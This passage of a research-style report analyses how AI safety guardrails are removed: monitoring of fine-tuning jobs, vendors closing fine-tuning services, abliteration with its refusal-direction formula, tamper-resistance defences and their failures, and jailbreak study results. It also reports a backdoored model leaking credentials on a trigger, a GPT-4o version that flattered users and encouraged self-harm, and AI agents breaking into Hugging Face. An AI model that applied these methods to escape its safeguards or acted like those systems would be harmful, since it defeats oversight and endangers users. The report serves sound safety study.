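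Because the vendor holds the weights, it can also monitor the model's activations while the model runs. Youstra and colleagues trained a probe, like those of Tian and colleagues, to flag harmful requests from the activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-70B. They tested it on seven versions of the model that they had fine-tuned with disguised attacks. The probe detected more than 99% of the harmful material on average, and 96.8% in the worst case.

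Other monitors did worse on their hardest cases. A separate AI model that read the same material caught as little as 45.8%, even with a warning about disguised messages in its instructions. When the researchers asked the tuned model to check the material, its lowest rate was 87.4%, but a vendor can hardly trust a monitor that an attacker has trained.

The probe worked across different tuned models partly because the team trained it on several of them at once. It generalised poorly when trained only on undisguised harmful text. It did recognise one type of disguise that was absent from its training, so it hadn't simply memorised the attacks. Youstra and colleagues didn't test it against people who know about the probe and try to defeat it, which is the test a vendor would most want. They also used Llama, an open-weight model, as a stand-in for closed models.

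Monitoring accounts is slower but can detect patterns that no single answer reveals. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly exceeds a high threshold, and cuts off its access to the model if this continues, usually after seven days. If the organisation labels its requests by user, OpenAI can block one end user instead of the whole organisation.

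It is unclear how much of this applies to fine-tuned models. The guide describes the process for GPT-5 and later models, but OpenAI offers supervised fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but the checks it documents for them are the pre-deployment tests in 13 categories. The restrictions on individual users currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so someone running a fraud might not trigger them.

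Logs would help a vendor work out afterwards what went wrong, but customers have good reasons not to want their data kept. For its safety evaluations, Microsoft stores no training data and logs only whether the model is fit to deploy. It doesn't store prompts or answers for content filtering either. This protects a hospital that trains a model on patient notes, but it also means an investigator may not be able to find out from the filter's records what a suspicious customer asked.

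Running several controls is better than relying on one, but one well-designed attack can defeat two controls for the same reason. The eight attacks that Egler, Schulman and Carlini used had been chosen because their data looked harmless, and some of the resulting models also looked safe on standard tests. So if screening, testing and filtering each missed half of all attacks, more would get past all three than the one in eight expected if their misses were independent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

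Revocation works against any attack that the vendor notices, however the attacker managed it. A scammer who needs a tuned model every day loses it when the vendor closes the account, but revocation may come too late if the attacker only wanted the answer to a single dangerous question, since they may have saved it within minutes of the model going live.

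## What access developers of closed models give

Checks on fine-tuning jobs matter only while a vendor accepts such jobs, and OpenAI is about to stop accepting them. Its fine-tuning service was open to new customers until May 2026, and outside researchers ran many of their attacks through it. By December 2026, only some existing customers could still start a job.

### How OpenAI closed its service

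OpenAI used to promote fine-tuning heavily. Its August 2024 launch announcement, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, called it one of the features developers had requested most. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, recalls that the company's 2025 guidance for businesses compared an ordinary GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. As late as April 2026, OpenAI staff told customers that fine-tuning was staying, although the list of models customers could tune included no GPT-5 model.

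OpenAI began winding down its fine-tuning service on May 7, 2026, when it barred organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job from starting one. On July 2 it also barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027.

In August 2026, these rules would stop an honest newcomer from starting a fine-tuning job, but would let an organisation that had trained the refusals out of a model in April start more jobs, provided that it was still using a tuned model and OpenAI had not banned it.

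Existing variants run only until OpenAI retires the model they came from. It retires GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each on January 14, 2027, so a customer who trained a variant of GPT-4.1 on January 5 could use it for nine days. OpenAI's August 2026 *Deprecations* scheduled the tuned versions of several other models for retirement on October 23, 2026. These included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Qi and colleagues had attacked, and o4-mini, the only model for which OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning. Reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI was therefore due to end about eleven weeks before the deadline for new fine-tuning jobs.

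By mid-January 2027, OpenAI will have retired every model on its August list of tunable models. Large customers may be an exception, because OpenAI's sales team can sometimes arrange dedicated computing capacity that keeps a model available to one developer after its shutdown. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this includes tuned variants.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI gave commercial reasons in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting was "now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses required fine-tuning.

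A user in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI was closing self-serve fine-tuning to save money, and complained that the closure hurt the main appeal of its services.

The commentators whom Sawers cites mostly accept the economic account. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, thinks that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for vendors and users alike. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI systems, sees a split. A few specialised firms, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. (Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells software for that surrounding work, so the story suits his publisher. The email supports its main point, though.)

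OpenAI has not given safety as a reason for the closure, although researchers had spent years showing that customers could use the service to remove a model's refusals. Neither the passages that Sawers quotes nor OpenAI's public notices about the wind-down mention safety.

The short notice OpenAI is giving before it retires GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is weak evidence that safety or compliance concerns explain the closing of its fine-tuning platform. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless such concerns require a faster timeline, and its schedule gives these two models only three months. But OpenAI doesn't invoke that exception for them, and retiring a model is a different decision from closing the platform.

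The wind-down also covers only self-serve fine-tuning, where the customer starts a job without talking to anyone. In April 2024, OpenAI was expanding a programme in which its researchers worked with a client to train a model for a particular field. It is not established whether that programme still accepts clients, so a large company may be able to negotiate for fine-tuning that OpenAI no longer sells on its website.

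### The same models at Microsoft

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, where it trains variants for customers and sets its own end dates for that training.

Those dates have moved. In a February post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) reported that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with tuned versions of the two models. The post promised existing customers that they could train new versions until at least the end of September 2026. davevoutila expected Microsoft to be the only provider of this training from April, but OpenAI still accepted newcomers that month, and its customer guide, *Model optimization*, still listed GPT-4o for training with images in August. By June, Microsoft had postponed the earliest end of training to April 2027, and the shutdown of the tuned models from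 March to October 2027.

Access to a single model can depend on which company hosts it. For GPT-4.1, the table shows who can order a fine-tuning job from each host, according to OpenAI's schedule of November 2026 and Microsoft's of June 2026.

| Date | Through OpenAI | Through Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | New and existing customers | New and existing customers |
| August 2026 | Existing customers with recent use of a tuned model | New and existing customers |
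| December 2026 | Existing customers with recent use of a tuned model | Existing customers |
| February 2027 | Nobody, and existing variants no longer run | Existing customers |
| November 2027 | Nobody | Existing variants no longer run |

In February 2027, outsiders should no longer be able to have GPT-4.1 fine-tuned through OpenAI, but some should still be able to have it fine-tuned elsewhere. The host also determines how long a fine-tuned variant lasts. A variant of GPT-4.1 trained through Microsoft can run until October 14, 2027, nine months longer than one trained through OpenAI, unless Microsoft finds a reason to shut it down sooner.

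Microsoft also offers training for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5. At the end of May, Microsoft (2026) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had moved from preview to general availability. Microsoft's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning for OpenAI models, however, describes access to GPT-5 as invitation-only. It refers interested customers to their account team and doesn't give the criteria for an invitation. Any customer could use the same method on o4-mini at the time.

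OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5 from its own API on December 11, 2026, while Microsoft planned in its June schedule to keep it until February 6, 2027. If both dates hold, a few invited companies will be able to fine-tune it through Microsoft for about two months after OpenAI removes it.

Microsoft's platform lets a customer's ordinary users train a model, but only people with an owner's role can deploy it. An ordinary user who trained a harmful variant would therefore need an owner to deploy it. This helps when a single employee misuses their access, but not when the customer itself is the attacker.

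### How old the tunable models are

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, its newest tunable model, in April 2025. By November 2026 it was advising users of GPT-5, a later model, to move to GPT-6.1 Sol. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 it recommended GPT-6 Luna, which it also recommended for GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. These recommendations reflect price and speed as well as ability, so they don't measure the gap in ability between the models. Still, OpenAI evidently thinks one of its lighter current models is good enough for GPT-4.1 users.

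At Microsoft, the gap between the models customers can prompt and those they can fine-tune is smaller but still wide. By the end of July 2026, customers could prompt GPT-5.6, which Microsoft had made available in 28 regions from the first day. The newest OpenAI model that any of them were known to be able to fine-tune was GPT-5, then almost a year old.

The models that customers can fine-tune are older, which limits the harm from removing their refusals. A customer who fine-tunes the refusals out of GPT-4.1 gets GPT-4.1's capabilities, but not those that only GPT-6.1 has. This limit is weak if the older model can already give dangerous help.

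### Google, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and Mistral

The evidence about other vendors is weaker. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that business customers could still have Google's Gemini tuned through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, and Anthropic's Claude tuned through Amazon Bedrock. This is one sentence in an article about OpenAI, and it doesn't name a version of either model, so it is evidence that some version of each could be tuned that spring, but not that the strongest versions could.

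The evidence is firmer for Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models. In May 2026, Microsoft listed Mistral Large (version 2411), Mistral Nemo and Ministral 3B among the models that customers could train on examples. The list included no Claude or Grok models, although customers could send prompts to both families through Microsoft. xAI, which makes Grok, might still offer training elsewhere.

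Preference training is one of the methods listed in the table. The customer supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

| Vendor and route | Newest tunable model | Method | Who may order a job | Distance from newer models | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own service | GPT-4.1 | Supervised, preference | Existing customers with recent use, until January 6, 2027 | Behind GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 | August and November 2026 |
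| OpenAI models at Microsoft | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Invited customers | Behind GPT-5.6 | May to July 2026 |
| Google, through Vertex AI | A Gemini model, version not established | Not established | Business customers | Not established | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock | A Claude model, version not established | Not established | Business customers | Not established | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, directly | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |
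| Amazon's own models | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |
| xAI, own service | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |
| Mistral models at Microsoft | Mistral Large (2411) | Supervised | Microsoft's customers | Behind Mistral Large 3 | May and June 2026 |
| Mistral, own service | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |

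A cell marked "not established" is not evidence that a vendor refuses to train its models for outsiders. The completed cells may go out of date quickly. OpenAI changed its rules or its list of tunable models in May, July and October 2026, and both will change again in January.

### Fewer safeguards without fine-tuning

The developer of a closed model can also remove safeguards itself and decide who may use the less guarded version, which those users then get without any fine-tuning of their own.

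Often those people work for the developer, as Wang and colleagues did when they studied OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o.

Developers can also offer outside evaluators a helpful-only model or switched-off filters, which Charnock and colleagues list as separate options. An evaluator who wants to know the most harm a model could do needs both, because they learn very little from a refusal about whether the model could have answered, and they may never see an answer that a filter blocks. This is a good reason for developers to offer such access, even though a careless or dishonest evaluator could misuse it.

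Some customers now also get different safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic had a general version of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, and a version of the same model with different safeguards for vetted customers, Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is meant to give vetted organisations less restrictive safeguards for cybersecurity work. Less restrictive safeguards are useful to companies that defend networks, since testing a defence involves many of the same steps as an attack.

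Other listings show the same practice. In June 2026, Microsoft's catalogue labelled Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, a "gated research preview" and listed it alongside Claude models without that label. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview on February 1, 2027. It names a specific replacement for the other models on its retirement schedule, but for this one it recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you", which implies that customers don't all have access to the same cyber model.

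If the public Fable 5.1 and the vetted customers' Mythos 5.1 differ only in their external filters, they can share one set of weights, and vetted customers get a model with the same trained refusals as the public version. If Anthropic also trained Mythos to refuse less, Anthropic itself has changed the weights. A vetted customer who gets an answer that Fable would have withheld can't easily tell whether the filters or the training made the difference.

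With vetted access, the developer decides which safeguards to relax for a cybersecurity firm and can leave the rest in place. With fine-tuning, the safeguards removed depend on the customer's data, and this sometimes happens without the customer knowing. But vetted access can include much newer models than the ones customers may fine-tune, so an attacker might gain more from a stolen login at a vetted firm than from permission to fine-tune GPT-4.1.

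### A product decision

The repaired third premise of the argument that only open-weight models are exposed is that no outsider can order an update from anyone who has the weights. This already seems to be true of OpenAI's newest models on the company's own self-serve platform. OpenAI's list of tunable models stopped at GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Sawers reports that the company won't add new models during the wind-down. From January 6, 2027, the premise will be true of every model on that platform, but it will remain false of GPT-4.1 at Microsoft for as long as existing customers can train it there.

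In April 2026, new customers could order fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 even though its weights were on servers they could not access. OpenAI has since reduced the fine-tuning access it sells, without making the weights any more secret.

OpenAI could also reopen its fine-tuning service. It gave falling demand as its reason for closing the service, and demand could return, for instance if rivals start to win customers by offering fine-tuning. OpenAI might be slower to reopen the service if it had closed it because it judged fine-tuning too dangerous, but it has not given that reason. Microsoft extended its own deadlines by about six months between February and June 2026. Anyone assessing a particular closed model has to check what its developer and each host currently sell, and check again when those terms change.

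## What a downloaded copy allows that a vendor's service does not

Fine-tuning can remove guardrails from closed models as well as open-weight ones, but downloading the weights gives a person more freedom. Unlike a customer of a fine-tuning API, someone with a copy can train it in private as often as they like, edit the weights directly, run the model without filters or logs, and keep it indefinitely. A vendor can change or end its fine-tuning service, but nobody can impose new terms on someone who has already downloaded a model's weights.

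### Training and use that nobody else sees

Someone who trains a downloaded model can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, while a customer whose training files keep failing a vendor's checks may lose the account. Researchers use this freedom too. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran 40 trials of each of nine attacks on every model to find the most damaging form of each attack. That made 360 trials per model, and a vendor would probably have stopped a customer long before then.

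Developers can publish filters along with a model's weights, but users can trivially disable the filters, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026).

No vendor handles the prompts, so there are no central records of what people ask. The evidence of misuse that WXXI News collected in May 2026 is therefore anecdotal and doesn't establish how common misuse is. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic, the free tool that the Financial Times reporters used on Llama 3.3. Police may also use such models to simulate terrorist attacks.

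A developer also can't take back a downloaded model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People download that model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could publish a better version, but everyone with the old one could keep using it.

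This freedom can also hurt honest users, because whoever passes a model on may have altered it first. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models as an experiment. The backdoor stayed dormant until a trigger appeared, and then the model, running in a coding tool, leaked a project's login credentials. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published, because testing a model's behaviour can't establish where it came from.

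### Abliteration

Abliteration, unlike fine-tuning, requires access to the weights. It relies on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations.

While a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a longer list works like an arrow in a space with more dimensions. On average, the arrow extends further in one particular direction when the request is harmful than when it is harmless. If that direction is suppressed, the model mostly stops refusing. In symbols, suppressing it means replacing the activations h with

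h′ = h − (r · h) r

where r is an arrow of length 1 that points in the refusal direction, and r · h measures how far h extends that way.

As a toy example, let h be (3, 4) and r be (0, 1). Then r · h is 4, and h′ is (3, 0). The second number, which carried the signal to refuse, becomes zero, and the first is unchanged. In a real model, the refusal direction combines many numbers, but anything at right angles to it is still unchanged. This helps explain why a model can stop refusing and keep most of its knowledge. Abliteration usually makes the change permanent by altering the weights, so the model no longer produces a signal in that direction for any prompt.

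The edit may also affect how the model represents a harmful request. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, compared the activations of an abliterated one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The activations for the two groups were clearly separate before the model began to write. As it wrote, the activations for the harmful requests it answered drifted towards those for the harmless ones. It refused all the harmful requests whose activations stayed separate, but it also refused several whose activations had drifted, so the drift doesn't fully explain why it answered the others.

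Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. WXXI News reports that they now outnumber models that lost their guardrails in other ways. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that removing guardrails once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory but now takes only a laptop costing about $400. Many of the 6,000 are versions of the same original models, though. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss alone in their opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

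### Editing compared with fine-tuning

Someone with a copy of a model can either edit it or fine-tune it. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) tests both methods on three instruction-tuned models and three reasoning models related to them. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Type | Before | After fine-tuning | After editing |
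|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | Reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% |

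Editing cut refusal rates by an average of 74.4% in the instruction-tuned models and 29.3% in the reasoning models. Fine-tuning cut them by 62.3% and 45.3%, respectively. These are relative cuts, so the last model's fall of 12.8 percentage points, from 39.3% to 26.5%, counts as 32.5%. Each method worked better on three of the six models.

Editing barely affected Qwen3-4B Thinking, which still refused 70.6% of the requests. Its refusals may not depend on a single direction, or the method may have picked a poor one. Arditi and colleagues developed the method on models that don't reason before answering, and Halloran made only minimal changes to their software.

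The edited models kept more of their ability than the fine-tuned ones. Across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, scores fell by an average of 2.2% after editing and 13.4% after fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B Thinking was again the exception and lost more from editing. The fine-tuned models also made more things up. When they summarised council meetings, the share of summaries that contradicted the transcript rose by an average of 41.2 percentage points, compared with a fall of 1.7 points after editing.

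Halloran concludes that editing produces far more dangerous models than fine-tuning does, and that fine-tuned models make poor assistants for an attacker. Some of the evidence is weak. On a test of willingness to help with cyberattacks, all six edited models scored higher than their fine-tuned counterparts. But the original Llama-3.1-8B had already helped with 98.1% of the requests, so the test could hardly detect an improvement in that model.

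The loss of ability after fine-tuning may also be due to the method and settings used. Halloran used the same settings for every model and took the method from research on getting harmful data past a vendor's moderation, which the owner of a copy doesn't need to do. Hossain and colleagues searched for good settings for each model and found fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and kept at least 90% of their score on a broad knowledge test. But Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, also found that editing preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a model's abilities mostly intact, though editing probably damages them less.

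For closed models, fine-tuning is a customer's only option. Halloran found one fine-tuning method less effective at producing capable assistants, but that method had already worked on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service.

### Weights that resist tampering

Open-weight models would be much safer to release if developers could make their guardrails survive later changes to the weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, including TAR and SEAM.

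A developer who uses TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training. After each simulated attack, the algorithm checks whether the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. It then adjusts the original weights to make refusal more likely after the next attack.

SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Training on a harmful answer pushes each weight up or down, and so does training on a useful answer. Let g be the list of all the pushes from harmful answers and k the list from useful ones. The algorithm reduces

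cos(g, k) = (g · k) / (|g| |k|)

which is 1 when the two lists push the weights in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. If the value is close to −1, an attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers also trains it away from useful ones, and ends up with a model that isn't much good for anything.

Both defences are designed for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Kuo and colleagues instead abliterated protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 96% for the SEAM version and from 4% to 62% for the TAR version. These figures somewhat overstate what a single edit achieves, because the researchers produced up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any of them answered it. But one well-chosen edit of the SEAM version produced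 harmful answers to 84% of the requests.

The team then proposed its own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, the algorithm abliterates a temporary copy of the model and measures how likely that copy is to write harmful text. It then adjusts the original weights to make harmful text less likely after abliteration. The table shows how often versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to a different set of requests, BeaverTails, after each kind of attack.

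| Protection | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against abliteration but not against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best overall protection, but abliteration still drew harmful answers to two-thirds of the requests. The results varied a lot with the setup. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with the same model and requests, abliteration drew harmful answers from the TAR version to only 26% of the requests.

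Protection can also make a model less useful. A small Gemma model that had answered every harmless request in a test refused 11% of them after ART. TAR reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 68.0% to 47.4%.

### The claim that every open-weight model can be made harmful

In *TamperBench*, which appeared in the proceedings of an August 2026 conference, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models. All but a few of their experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. They allowed each attacked model to lose up to 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a model that had scored 50% could fall to 45%. Their claim is narrower than the one in that month's news reports about the study, which said that researchers had made every open-weight model they tested harmful without any loss of ability.

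The team scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack raised the average score above 0.74. In smaller follow-up experiments, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, so the weakness isn't confined to small models.

Some of the 21 models had few guardrails to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack, and several others were base models without safety training. But attacks also succeeded against Meta's safety-trained Llama models and five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. The most resistant of the five used TAR. It scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, partly because it often ignored the answer format.

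When the researchers dropped the limit on lost ability and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The resulting model would agree to almost any request but probably couldn't help much with it.

In a study of open-weight models, the strongest attack on most of them was a form of jailbreak-tuning, a kind of fine-tuning that Murphy and colleagues had used against closed models through vendors' APIs. The method therefore doesn't require a downloaded copy, but having one makes the attack easier, because the researchers could try many settings and had no screening to get past.

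Defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. With a defence called Booster and carefully chosen settings, Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Against the full-strength attack, none of the tuned defences kept any model's score below 0.82. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome enough.

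Making an attack difficult gives a published model only limited protection. The difficulty may put off most people, but one skilled person can carry out the attack and upload the result for everyone else. Hugging Face hosts thousands of abliterated models, which people can use without editing any weights themselves.

### Willingness and ability

How dangerous a model is when it answers every dangerous request depends on how good its answers are. *TamperBench* can't establish that, because its harmfulness score reflects whether an answer is compliant, specific and convincing, and a convincing answer can still be wrong.

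Dombrowski and colleagues measured the two properties separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on technical questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The accuracy comes from a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate comes from a separate set of openly dangerous requests. The "safety gap" is the researchers' term for how much the product of these two figures rises after someone removes the guardrails.

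Suppose a large model answers 70% of technical questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.035. If removing the guardrails raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 0.665, a gap of 0.63. A small model with 30% accuracy and the same compliance rates would go from 0.015 to 0.285, a gap of 0.27. Losing the guardrails matters more in the more accurate model, even though they failed equally in both. The researchers found that the gap widened with size in Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

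The measure is crude. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, and the small model in the example has hardly any of the relevant knowledge. Picking the right option is also much easier than guiding somebody through laboratory work. The researchers chose this proxy because they knew of no test with realistic dangerous requests and expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

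OpenAI tested ability more directly before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, instead of merely removing its refusals. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

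The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" risk level in both fields under the company's safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss increased the biology capabilities available only slightly, if at all. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is decent evidence that removing a model's guardrails doesn't necessarily make it exceptionally dangerous. But OpenAI judged its own model by its own standard, and the result applies to one model from 2025. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

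Developers can also try to limit a model's abilities by removing dangerous material from its pre-training text. Prompting, fine-tuning or editing the weights can't make a model reveal something it never learned, although someone could still try to teach it. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but that one version of it was ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. It may be hard to use in cybersecurity, because attacking a network takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

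### How far open-weight models trail

gpt-oss is reassuring only while open-weight models stay well below dangerous levels of ability. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

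Other estimates are longer. Casper and colleagues estimated the gap at 6 to 12 months in March 2026, relying on work from 2024 and 2025. These figures come from different tests, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed, but none exceeds a year.

A lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models can still be useful. Security researchers told WXXI News that companies with access to the strongest closed models may be able to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers can use open-weight models to exploit them. This only works if the companies fix the flaws during those months, because an open-weight model with similar skills can't be withdrawn once it is released.

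GPT-4.1, the newest model that OpenAI's customers can still fine-tune, dates from April 2025. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models, the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 should be well ahead of GPT-4.1. When vendors offered fine-tuning for their strongest models, it was a way to get an unusually capable model without refusals, but for most people it no longer is.

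### The case for open weights

On July 24, 2026, technology companies and industry organisations published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories, among them Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The letter soon had 32 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

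Much of the letter is about economics. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on a published model without paying to train one from scratch. They can keep their data on their own machines, choose a cheaper model for simple work, and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories also expect competition to spread the gains from AI more widely.

On safety, they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of a published model and altered versions are hard to trace. But they write that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, 2026). Outsiders can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it.

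The research on guardrails supports that last point, since most of it depended on open-weight models. But finding a weakness doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. When researchers find a security flaw in ordinary software, the developer can release a fix, and most users will install it. Someone who downloaded a model because its guardrails are easy to remove has no reason to replace it with one whose guardrails are harder to remove.

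A real case supports the letter's argument about defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. A vendor could keep guardrails meant for attackers from hindering defenders by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do for some customers, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

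The signatories have commercial reasons to oppose restrictions. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has the opposite interest. Its head of international business, Guillaume Princen, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation disagrees. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, he argues that both kinds of model have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the vulnerabilities they can see.

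## What this means for jailbreaks against closed models

A prompt jailbreak requires neither a copy of the model's weights nor an update to them, so blocking customers from fine-tuning doesn't prevent it. After OpenAI's fine-tuning service ends in January 2027, anyone with an account will still be able to try to write prompts that get its newest models to answer forbidden requests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading developers' models to test their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, from December 2025, describes two years of testing, so the finding doesn't cover the models of 2026.

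Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two that were released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the first, using a publicly known weakness, and over seven hours to get them from the second, which required a new attack. But this progress varies by type of harmful content. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

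More capable models aren't necessarily better at resisting attacks. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

### Three routes compared

Someone who wants answers from a model that refuses can look for a prompt that gets past the refusal, have the vendor fine-tune a closed model, or download a model and fine-tune it.

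| | Prompt jailbreak of a closed model | Fine-tuning by the vendor | Fine-tuning a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How long it lasts** | One conversation, but anyone can reuse the prompt until it stops working | Until the vendor deletes or retires the variant | As long as anyone keeps the file |
| **Share of harmful requests answered** | Almost none to nearly all, depending on the attack, the subject and the filter | Most, in successful attacks, unless a filter blocks the answers | Most or nearly all |
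| **Quality of the answers** | Slightly to severely reduced | Often close to the original | Often close to the original, but poor settings can ruin it |
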